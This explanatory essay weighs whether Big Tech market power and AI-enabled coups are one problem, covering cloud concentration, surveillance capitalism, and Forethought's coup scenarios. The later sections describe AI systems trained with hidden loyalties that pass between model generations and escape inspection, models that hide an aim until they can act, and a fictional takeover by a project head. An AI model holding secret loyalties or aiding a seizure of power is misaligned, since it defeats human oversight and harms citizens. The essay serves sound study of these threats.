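# Whether Big Tech market power and AI-enabled seizures of power are one problem

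## What are the two worries, and what would make them one problem?

A few companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and this concentration worries two groups for different reasons. Critics of Big Tech are the ethics scholars, lawyers and campaigners who study the power that technology companies hold now, and they say a few firms already make decisions for everyone else without having to answer for them. Safety researchers study catastrophic risks from AI systems more capable than today's, and some fear that one person or a small group could use such systems to take over a state. Both worries are about power that nobody can check, which raises the question of whether they are one problem at two scales. The answer matters because some remedies, such as gathering advanced AI into a single public project, might relieve one worry and aggravate the other.

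### The two worries

The critics worry about the power that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and a few others already hold. In their view, these companies set the terms on which other people work, trade and get information, and those people have little say. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in the institute's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate* that the public should have a voice in "whether and under what conditions" anyone uses AI. Contractors in Kenya, for example, reportedly earned poverty-level wages for reviewing graphic content to improve OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The philosopher Émile Torres cited this in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* as a harm OpenAI had already caused. The critics object both to the pay and to how little workers in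 that position can do to contest the terms.

The safety researchers' worry is mostly about the future. The research organisation Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* says the people most likely to try to seize power with advanced AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and it considers established democracies vulnerable too. Suppose a president wants to stay in office after losing an election. Today that president needs soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse that the attempt fails. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators depend on other people in this way. AI systems that could do the soldiers' and civil servants' jobs and obeyed only the president would remove that dependence. A related fear is that one company or government might get so far ahead that it alone has the most powerful AI.

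### The basic terms

Market power is a company's ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals. For example, a firm that rents out computing capacity has market power if it can raise its prices by a fifth and keep its customers because they have nowhere else to go. Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, is the law against monopolies and agreements between rivals that restrict competition.

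A frontier company is one that trains the most capable AI models of its time, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Only some frontier companies belong to Big Tech. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group, and an AI-enabled coup is one that advanced AI makes possible. Market power and the capacity for a coup can exist separately. A supermarket chain may dominate its region without being able to overthrow a government, and a general may command enough troops for a coup without having any market power.

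Accountability means that people who hold power have to answer for its use to others who can contest that use, refuse it or remove them. A defendant can appeal a ruling, a shopper can refuse a bad bargain, and voters can remove a minister. Unaccountable power is power over people who can do none of these things. Accountability comes in degrees, and a company whose customers can easily leave is accountable to them even though they have no vote on its chief executive.

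### How the two communities came apart

AI ethics and AI safety both took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI in practice, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Their origins differ. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the safety field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about what might happen once machines surpassed people. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned those concerns into an engineering agenda, with problems such as how to supervise a system whose work people cannot fully check. Much of the field's direction came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to put money and effort where they will do the most good.

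AI ethics drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers looked at systems already in use and asked whom they harmed, for instance when a model reproduced the prejudices in its training data. The field's two main conferences both date from 2018, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Most critics of Big Tech who work on AI belong to this tradition or draw on it, though antitrust lawyers came from a different one.

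By November 2022, relations between the AI ethics and AI safety communities were bad. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just joined OpenAI for a year, told an audience in Texas that he had until recently thought the two names meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) finds the remark too pointed but truer than one might wish.

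The quarrel became public in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks. Its signatories, more than 27,000 by early May, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The first work cited in its footnotes was a paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called it a privilege to ignore "active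 harms right now". Two months later, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

A disagreement about facts underlay the bad temper. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) says the camps arguably differ most over how likely AI is to escape human control, with one side expecting it eventually and the other thinking the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. If the danger is remote, then working on it diverts money and attention from people whom AI is harming today, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. If it is real, working only on present harms looks badly incomplete. Each side also resented how it had been treated. Some ethics researchers had lost jobs for raising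 concerns, and safety researchers complained that they were mocked rather than given counter-arguments. Another objection was practical, since engineers often could not tell how to build a demand for "justice" into a model.

The little evidence there is does not support the distraction argument. Häggström, who says he mostly sympathises with the safety side, describes two early studies. In one, Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the 2023 letters. ChatGPT also made AI newsworthy that year, so the gain may have had nothing to do with the letters. In the other, an experiment by Friedrich, people who read about safety concerns became more supportive of tackling ethics problems. Häggström had expected both camps to be telling each other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

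Later counts of research papers show that the fields have stayed far apart. Roytburg and Miller analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 3,555 papers by how seriously they dealt with the other field, and put 95.4% in a category they call disengagement. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's framing outright. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so, which fits Häggström's impression.

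It is easy to read too much into the 95.4% figure, because any paper that barely touches the other field counts as disengaged. That includes many technical papers, such as those on handling noisy data, whose authors had no reason to bring up the quarrel. A language model also produced the scores, and its initial agreement with the researchers' own reading was modest, at 0.48 and 0.38 on the two scales, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers reviewed the disputed papers with the model's reasons in front of them, but that procedure would tend to raise agreement anyway. Even so, two different methods point to the same separation.

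### Why power might bring them together

Both sides of the 2023 quarrel complained about power. The signatories of the pause letter wrote that decisions about the future of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Bender and her co-authors listed "the concentration of power in the hands of a few people" among the present dangers in their reply, which is quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* counts limited accountability and competitive pressure among the root causes that both camps want to address.

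The fear of a coup also avoids the dispute that divided them most, over whether AI could turn on humanity, because in the simplest coup scenario the AI does exactly what its owner wants. A critic who finds that idea absurd can still fear an executive or a president with an obedient AI. But that critic would have to grant that AI could surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattack, as Forethought's scenarios assume. Some ethics scholars resist such claims, arguing that fears about loss of control presume abilities that real systems often lack, so the disagreement over capability remains.

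Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work by Kasirzadeh that places biased algorithms today and loss of control later on a "common continuum of power asymmetry". They also say that safety and ethics researchers could fail to agree on whether companies should release their models for anyone to use, because the safety concern about misuse conflicts with the ethics concern about who controls AI and who can afford it. The central disagreement is how much centralised control is justified, so people who agree that concentrated power is dangerous can still want opposite things done about it. The two fields have so far made little use of their common ground. Of the 38 safety papers that seriously connect the two fields, 13 discuss public oversight, compared with 1 of the 21 such ethics papers.

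### Three tests

Whether the two worries are one problem depends on whether they share a cause, a missing check or a remedy, not just on a shared dislike of unchecked power. Evidence can settle these three tests separately, and problems can pass one but fail another. Two problems share a cause if one condition produces both, so that removing it would weaken both. They share a missing check if the same absent inspector, rule or right could have stopped both. They share a remedy if a single measure would reduce both.

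An industrial case illustrates the difference. TPC Group ran a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, that made butadiene, a flammable gas that is used in tyres and plastics and can cause cancer. The plant endangered its neighbours in two ways, and the everyday danger was leaks. The Texas Tribune's *Ahead of explosion, Port Neches plant reported an increase of rogue emissions* (2020) reports that a 2017 settlement with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required the company to put monitors along its fence and act when readings repeatedly passed 25 parts per billion. The leaks got worse during 2019, and one reading in September reached 14,846.

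The other danger was an explosion, which happened on 27 November 2019. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2022) traced it to a section of pipe left idle while a pump was out of service for several months. Popcorn polymer, a solid that can form in butadiene and grow faster and faster, built up in the pipe until the pipe burst. According to the Texas Tribune's *Federal report identifies cause of 2019 Port Neches chemical plant explosion* (2022), 6,000 gallons of butadiene escaped in under a minute, and people felt the blast up to 30 miles away.

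Whether the leaks and the explosion share a cause depends on how closely one looks. Mechanically they had little in common, since the September reading came from a failed valve connection and the explosion from polymer in an unused pipe. The management failures look much more alike. KHOU 11, a Houston television station, analysed official records and found that better maintenance could have avoided the plant's pollution violations. The EPA's *TPC Group LLC Settlement Information Sheet* (2024) attributes the explosion to the company's failure to follow its own written procedures, which included flushing the lines every month. The same owner neglected both the maintenance and the procedures. But almost any two problems share a cause if it is described loosely enough, as "carelessness" or "greed", so the test is useful only when somebody could remove the cause.

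The plant is a better example of the missing check. The EPA had listed it as breaking clean-air law in every quarter since January 2017. The agency read the individual leak reports but told the Texas Tribune that it had "not conducted a trend analysis". State and federal officials had planned a week-long inspection for 9 December, twelve days after the plant blew up. A more forceful regulator might have caught both problems, but it would have needed to go inside to find the polymer in the pipes, because monitors on the fence only detect gas in the air.

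The two problems need different remedies. Leaks call for air monitoring and sound valves, but tight valves would not have stopped the polymer growing. Preventing the explosion required flushing or removing idle pipes, which the company's own hazard analysis had recommended in 2016 but managers never did. Flushing the pipes would have done little for neighbours breathing butadiene from a leaking valve. TPC's 2024 settlement with the government covered both dangers in one agreement, but it had to list separate measures for each.

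If two problems fail the remedy test, success against one is poor evidence of success against the other. BP learned this in 2005, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded that the company had cut everyday injuries substantially and had misread this as a sign that its larger hazards were under control (CBS News, *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*). The Chemical Safety Board similarly criticised the federal workplace regulator for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates and paying less attention to rare catastrophes as a result (EHS Today, 2007).

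## What do critics of Big Tech say the companies already do with their power?

Critics of Big Tech think debates about AI should start with who owns the underlying infrastructure and who can hold those owners accountable. Most debates, they say, instead ask whether ChatGPT is useful or whether one system is biased. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), written for the AI Now Institute, makes this case in full. It argues that AI, as companies now build it, strengthens a handful of already dominant firms, and that powerful organisations then use it on people who have no say in the matter. The report bases its argument on present systems because it treats predictions of superhuman AI as a story that suits the companies telling it.

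### How one advantage produces the next

The AI industry has several layers, starting with specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Cloud companies rent out this computing capacity, developers use it to train models on huge amounts of data, and products such as search engines and office software bring the models to users. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicts that the industry will become less competitive because the supply chain, the economics of development and the belief that bigger models are better all favour companies that are already large.

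Training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of chips, and Nvidia is the main seller. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had earned $65.3 billion in net income on $115.8 billion in revenue in a single quarter, with about 93% of the revenue coming from data centres. That 56% net margin suggests that buyers have few good alternatives, although a temporary shortage would also raise margins.

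The technology giants are among the biggest builders of data centres, and very few other firms could raise as much money as they plan to spend. According to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reported for the four companies in 2025.

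Owning data centres gives a company power over developers who have to rent them. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), a chapter of *Artificial Power*, describes OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. OpenAI got computing at a fraction of the normal cost, and in return it promised Microsoft billions of dollars in cloud spending and a share of its future revenue. By mid-2025 the arrangement was no longer exclusive, but Microsoft still had a right to 20% of OpenAI's revenue and access to its intellectual property. Anthropic made deals with both Amazon and Google. Even CoreWeave, a newer cloud company that competes with the larger ones, depended almost entirely on customers such as Microsoft.

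Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that customers find it hard to leave a cloud provider once they have fitted their data, security and staff training to it. In 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each held between 30% and 40% of the British market for cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Some customers may have stayed because they were satisfied, but so little switching puts only weak pressure on providers to keep prices down.

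Data differs from chips because anyone can copy it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from an old problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero, and the journalists and researchers who produce it struggle to earn a return. A company that can gather and process everyone's information can still profit, because it controls the output. AI widens this gap by making it much easier to extract value from material anybody can read. Vincent, Prewitt and Li see no natural limit to the concentration that could follow, since two pools of information are worth more combined than apart. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how much value has already moved from producers to AI companies.

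Even a good model needs users, and Big Tech companies can reach them through their older products. In 2024 a US federal court found that Google held an illegal monopoly in internet search. Google has since built its Gemini model into that search engine, so millions of people encounter the model without seeking it out. Microsoft promotes its Copilot assistant through the office software that companies already use. Older products can also help a model reach users through other firms. If a consulting firm such as Deloitte already runs on Google's cloud, it can add Gemini to its government contracts far more easily than it can add a rival's model.

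Profits from all these businesses pay for the next round of chips and for stakes in possible rivals. According to the AI Now Institute, Big Tech supplied two-thirds of all investment in generative AI start-ups in 2023. Some of that money comes back, because a start-up may spend it on its investor's cloud services. The AI Now Institute's *Tackle Corporate Concentration Across the Entire AI Stack* lists such circular deals, alongside mergers and acquisitions, among the ways the industry consolidates. Computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power.

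In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek seemed to break the loop when it released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest that had needed far less computing. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day, but shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. According to the AI Now Institute, they rose because cheap models help whoever owns the products and the data centres. Cheaper AI also tends to increase total use, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox, and the extra use fills the data centres again.

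These critics say the cloud companies gain whether computing is scarce or plentiful, which makes the claim difficult to test. A better test would be whether customers can leave and whether their prices fall when the cost of running a model falls.

### Surveillance capitalism

Market power explains how the companies stay dominant. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, tried to explain what they do with their users. She describes a mechanism that Google discovered in the early 2000s, when the dot-com crash had put it under pressure to make money.

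Google already kept records of what people typed and clicked, and used them to improve its search results. It then realised that the same records could predict which advertisements a particular person would click. Zuboff calls such data "behavioural surplus", meaning information about people's behaviour beyond what a company needs to provide its service. Google turns this surplus into predictions and sells them to advertisers, who are therefore the customers in this market, while users' behaviour is the raw material.

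Competition to make better predictions pushes companies to collect more data, then more kinds of data, which leads them from the web browser to the phone, the car and the living room. Eventually they find that the surest way to predict behaviour is to help bring it about. Zuboff's example is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game from Niantic, a company that began inside Google. Players walked around real streets to catch imaginary creatures, and businesses paid to become locations in the game, with fees that depended on how many players visited. Niantic was therefore paid for steering players who thought they were just following the game.

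Critics disagree about how much influence this gives a company. Zuboff emphasizes an experiment that Facebook ran on 61 million Americans on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Some users saw a reminder to vote that included pictures of friends who said they had voted. The researchers, who published their results in *Nature* in 2012, estimated that the reminders produced about 340,000 extra votes. But seeing the pictures raised a person's chance of voting by only about 0.4 percentage points. An effect of that size can matter in a close election, but it is far from control over anyone's mind. The writer Cory Doctorow argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that the companies exaggerate their powers of persuasion to impress advertisers, and that their real power comes from monopoly.

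Doctorow's objection has less force when a company uses its predictions to set terms rather than to persuade people. A shop that can estimate the most a customer will pay does not need to persuade her of anything. The AI Now Institute describes software that uses personal data to set individual prices for groceries and taxi rides. Ride-hailing companies use data in a similar way to pay drivers different amounts for the same work, and drivers usually cannot see how the company calculated their pay.

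AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel for users, could take the mechanism further. According to *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), the first successful agents will probably belong to platform companies and follow their business logic. An agent that reads someone's messages and handles their purchases would collect far more information than a search engine does, and its operator could take a cut of each transaction. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns that agents could concentrate political as well as market power. These are forecasts, and *Build Agent Advocates* also says agents give newcomers a major chance to displace today's platforms. But it predicts that the newcomers will take over the same position, so users might just get a different gatekeeper.

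### AI used on people

*Artificial Power* argues that people encounter AI more often when somebody else uses it to decide whether they get a job, a flat or a benefit payment than when they use it themselves. They may not know a system was involved, and they usually cannot opt out. The full text, the AI Now Institute's *2025 Landscape Report* (2025), collects more than a decade of cases.

Critics point to Amazon's warehouses, where the company tracked workers to the minute and could dismiss anyone who built up thirty minutes of "time off task" on three separate days within a year. Time spent going to the toilet or helping a colleague move a heavy package counted towards the total. In 2024 a US Senate investigation linked Amazon's productivity quotas to high injury rates and found that its workers were almost twice as likely to get hurt as those in other warehouses. Amazon rejected the findings.

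In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities began using an algorithm to flag suspicious claims for childcare benefit. It counted nationality as a risk factor, and people who were not Dutch often got higher scores. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, many of them on low incomes, and withdrew their benefits or imposed harsh penalties. The families took years to get the decisions overturned. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

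New York City launched a chatbot in 2023, built with Microsoft's AI services, to answer questions about city rules. It wrongly told one user that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining of sexual harassment. When the city asked what data Microsoft had trained the chatbot on, the company replied that this was proprietary. A city official then told a council member that the vendor should judge whether the tool worked. Neither the city nor the company would take responsibility for checking the legal advice residents were getting.

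The cases are good evidence that organisations use AI on people who struggle to challenge the results, but weaker evidence against Big Tech in particular. The Dutch state caused the harm in the benefits scandal, and it could have run the same system in a country with many competing AI suppliers. Many of the other examples involve companies outside Big Tech. RealPage, whose software recommended rents for more than three million American homes, belongs to a private equity firm.

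The AI Now Institute answers that smaller suppliers mostly run on the giants' clouds. It concedes that a sceptic might compare this to saying that a small business supports a utility monopoly by using electricity. It replies that the smaller companies are locked into their provider's cloud, and that cloud companies are likely to push their own models on them. If so, Big Tech's share of responsibility will grow, but that is a prediction about the market and does not explain the older cases.

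The case against AI also needs some updating. *Artificial Power* says that AI systems often fail at basic tasks and that no profitable uses were in sight in mid-2025. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The argument about power still holds, as *Artificial Power* says it should, because a system that judges people accurately can be just as hard to contest as one that makes mistakes.

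### Market power as private government

Some critics also say that the companies govern. In her 2017 book *Private Government*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson used that phrase for employers who rule their workers' lives without having to answer to them. Marciniak makes a similar argument about AI companies, using the term "private governance". A company governs in this sense when its contracts and technical choices set socially important conditions that the people affected cannot realistically negotiate.

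The companies' decisions affect what people can do with their rights to research and housing, even when those rights remain in law. A university may be legally free to study the most advanced models, but without enough computing power its researchers cannot check what a company claims about them. Terms of service can determine which research a company permits, how long it keeps data and when it suspends an account. In parts of London, data centres compete with new housing for scarce electricity, and the shortage has contributed to delays in building homes.

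Marciniak thinks the danger is greatest when four conditions hold together:

- people need the service to take part in economic or social life
- the provider is hard to replace
- its decisions are opaque
- no effective review is available

These conditions come close to defining unaccountable power. People cannot refuse a service they need and cannot replace, and they cannot contest a decision when they do not know the reasons for it and have nobody to appeal to. Size alone does not meet the conditions, and Marciniak says that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights. His article reviews examples but does not try to measure how common the problem is.

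Few of the documented cases meet all four conditions with a technology giant holding the power. New Yorkers could ignore the chatbot and telephone the city instead. A warehouse worker can look for another job, although this is little help where Amazon is the main employer. Dutch parents were in the worst position, but a public authority had power over them, rather than a technology giant.

The theory fits better where a business or public body has built its work on one supplier. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, points out that companies selling access to AI models also sell products that compete with their customers' products. Google's Gemini competes with independent email tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code with other programming tools. The supplier decides how customers that compete with it may use the model,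 and can cut them off. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* adds that today's platforms championed open access when they were small and needed it to reach customers, which is a reason to doubt that openness among AI companies will last.

### Evidence against the diagnosis

New companies have broken into the top group. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that the main players had hardly changed in two years, but its list included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, none of which is an old technology giant. Elon Musk founded xAI only in 2023. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025. The Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading in November 2026. Amazon, the leading cloud company, has had trouble turning its computing power into the best models. The Rundown AI reported in December 2026 that Amazon's new model, Ergo, trailed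 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, on two coding tests.

These examples are stronger evidence against the claim that nobody can enter the market than against the claim that power stays concentrated, because Anthropic grew with money and computing power from Amazon and Google and is now a giant itself. A company that can raise billions of dollars can enter the market, but critics object partly to the need for that much money.

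The companies' size may also have benefits that the critics leave out. *In AI, bigger firms mean faster progress*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites studies in which other companies used and cited a technology more widely after a large technology firm bought the company that invented it. Start-ups may also innovate more because they hope to be bought. This answers the charge that the giants buy inventions to bury them. It does not address accountability, since a company can spread useful technology and still dictate the terms on which people get it.

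Investors have also become less sure that dominance will be profitable. By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web, and the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported. Investors would not normally mark down the prospects of companies with secure control of a profitable market so fast.

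A crash would not necessarily reduce the largest firms' power, though. They could turn some of their data centres to ordinary cloud work and cancel or decline to renew some leases, while a start-up with one product and large debts might have to sell itself. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares the risk to the railway busts and warns that dominant companies could absorb their weakened rivals. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), likewise argues that a bust would probably not spread the benefits as widely as past ones did. The one exception it allows is open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run and change because their parameters have been released. Such models would survive the failure of the companies that made them, although users would still need somewhere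 to run them.

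## How could a small group use advanced AI to seize power?

A company can dominate cloud computing and still be unable to take over a government. A coup also needs willing participants, and the safety researchers fear that advanced AI would let a plotter do without them.

### Why coups are hard now

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Other scholars had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins.

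Suppose a colonel dislikes the government. He will still defend it if he expects other officers to, because he does not want to end up on the losing side or start a civil war. If he instead believes the rest of the army has joined the rebels, he will join too, even if he dislikes the rebels just as much. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their own politics had little to do with which side they chose (Orbach, 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*).

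Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", as Sutton (2016) notes in a review also titled *Seizing Power*. The usual method is to capture a radio station and announce that the army supports the coup. In episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Tom Davidson of Forethought describes another method from Singh's book. The plotters call the top generals to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

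When the bluff works, a coup needs very few troops. According to *AI-enabled coups*, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A bluff can also defeat the stronger side. In the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, but his side convinced the country that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on parliament.

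Bluffing that the army has changed sides is much harder in a mature democracy. Soldiers there are mostly loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so such an announcement would sound false.

Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In Japan in 1936, some senior generals sympathised with a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. The officers regarded the emperor as divine, so the revolt lost its support. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Sutton separately objects that coups led by generals may succeed more often because generals command more force, not because people find them more convincing. Orbach's cases weaken Singh's theory, but they also show that more people can stop a coup by refusing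 to go along with it than his theory implies.

New rulers also need cooperation after they seize power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

### Three ways AI could replace the people who refuse

Davidson wrote *AI-enabled coups* with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in April 2025. They assume AI that would surpass top human experts and run robots that do everything a soldier or a manual worker does. They see three ways such systems would make coups easier.

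A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Human subordinates can withdraw their loyalty, but whoever controls an AI system's training can largely decide in advance whom it obeys. Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that trained humans are more likely than a fully automated drone army to object to unlawful orders.

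Advanced AI could let a small group seize power even if nobody planned a coup. *AI-enabled coups* gives the example of an army that hurries to replace its soldiers with robots because a foreign power is threatening it. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. The right rule is also hard to write. If a president and a court disagree about what the law requires, a robot has to side with one of them, and an army will not want robots that question too many orders. Human soldiers face the same uncertainty, but they decide separately and some will refuse, whereas copies of a single AI system will tend to make the same decision.

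US law might permit an army of robots that obeyed only the president. Davidson told AXRP that nobody has ever required drones to check whether an order is legal, and that the president is commander-in-chief. He thinks such an army would go against the intention of the Constitution, but he is not confident that its wording rules one out.

Davidson suggests that a plotter could seize power by controlling only 10% of an army's AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Singh's logic would then apply to machines, and the outcome would depend on what the 90% did. Human officers wait to see who is winning, but developers could train AI systems to defend the legal government whatever the others seem to be doing. That would make an AI army harder to bluff than a human one.

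The second danger is secret loyalty, an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group. An army or ministry could buy such a system without knowing that it serves someone outside the chain of command. Researchers have built models that hide an aim until they can act on it. In 2025 such deception was basic and easy to detect, but nobody knows whether detection will keep up as models improve.

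Leaders of AI companies are in the best position to introduce secret loyalties, particularly once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. A chief executive could then instruct one generation to be secretly loyal to them, and each generation would pass that loyalty on to the next. By the time an army inspected an AI system, the loyalty might be several generations old, and the inspectors might have weaker AI than the company.

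The third danger is that a few people could have capabilities that nobody else has. If everyone had equally good AI, a plotter's opponents could use theirs to resist. But companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release models that are very good at hacking or weapons design. As models become more dangerous, companies may also restrict their employees' access, and a chief executive or head of state might demand an exemption. Today hundreds of researchers need access to a company's best models to do their jobs. If AI did those jobs, the company could cut off nearly everyone's access, and a few people might have systems much more powerful than anyone else realised.

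### One scenario, step by step

*AI-enabled coups* includes a fictional story that combines all three dangers. In 2030, the US government puts frontier AI development and the chips it needs under one authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves has broad powers but no army, and dozens of teams of human researchers know what the project is doing.

Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. This removes the people who could have refused an instruction or reported it.

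As the project nears superintelligence, Reeves starts to fear that the Pentagon will turn it into a weapon. He consults an AI adviser that only he can use, and it suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Reeves gives the order, and each generation of AI passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously but find nothing, because Prometheus is so far ahead of its competitors that nobody else has the expertise to check its work.

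The armed forces then buy drones, tanks and communication networks that depend on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals cannot override the machines, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

The plot could fail at several points. A researcher might speak out before the replacements were complete, or a rival project might have AI good enough to find the hidden loyalty. The army might buy from several suppliers, or keep enough human soldiers to fight back. This exact scenario is unlikely because all of these checks would have to be missing at once. But they could all disappear if one project were far ahead of the others. That project would have less use for human researchers and no equal to inspect it, and it would be the obvious supplier for the army.

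### Three kinds of takeover

Reeves's move against the president is a military coup because it uses the state's own armed forces. Someone without hidden loyalties to exploit could try to hack those forces instead. If one company's AI had designed most of an army's robots in a hurry, many might share the same flaws, and an attacker with much better AI could disable some and take over others.

AI could also help human soldiers carry out a coup. In another scenario from *AI-enabled coups*, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the army supports the coup and the outcome is settled. Plotters in Singh's cases used radio stations for the same purpose, but here the message comes from a source each officer already trusts.

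A group could also build its own force. Assembling a private army today takes many people and a long time, so the government would notice. A company whose AI could design and manufacture weapons without human workers might build a force faster and in secret. In one scenario, a company automates all its own work and builds factories and general-purpose robots, apparently for business. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, its chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones and uses the drones against military and government leaders.

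An elected leader can take over more gradually by removing the checks on his power. Political scientists call this backsliding, and in extreme cases an executive coup. Davidson cites Venezuela, once a healthy democracy, and Hungary, which he described in 2025 as increasingly autocratic. Mature democracies seem less protected against this than against military coups.

Governments lack the staff to use many of their legal powers fully, but cheap AI workers would let a president investigate every opponent for minor offences. If AI systems loyal to the president ran an electoral commission, no official there could refuse to falsify a count or expose the fraud to the press. Taxes on AI companies could also replace taxes on wages, so the government would depend less on whether its citizens prospered. *AI-enabled coups* compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live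 on oil or minerals to become less accountable.

In all three cases, AI could also make the seizure of power harder to undo. A ruler with enough obedient AI could replace striking workers, and even the allies who helped him take power. Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger of AI, after a takeover by AI itself, partly because he can easily imagine the new rulers keeping power for a very long time.

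### Who could attempt it

Heads of state start with the most authority. A president can openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and so has little need to make it secretly loyal. Military officials have weapons, and some may have clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools. Leaders of frontier AI companies have no troops and no legal claim to command any, but they control how their companies build the models.

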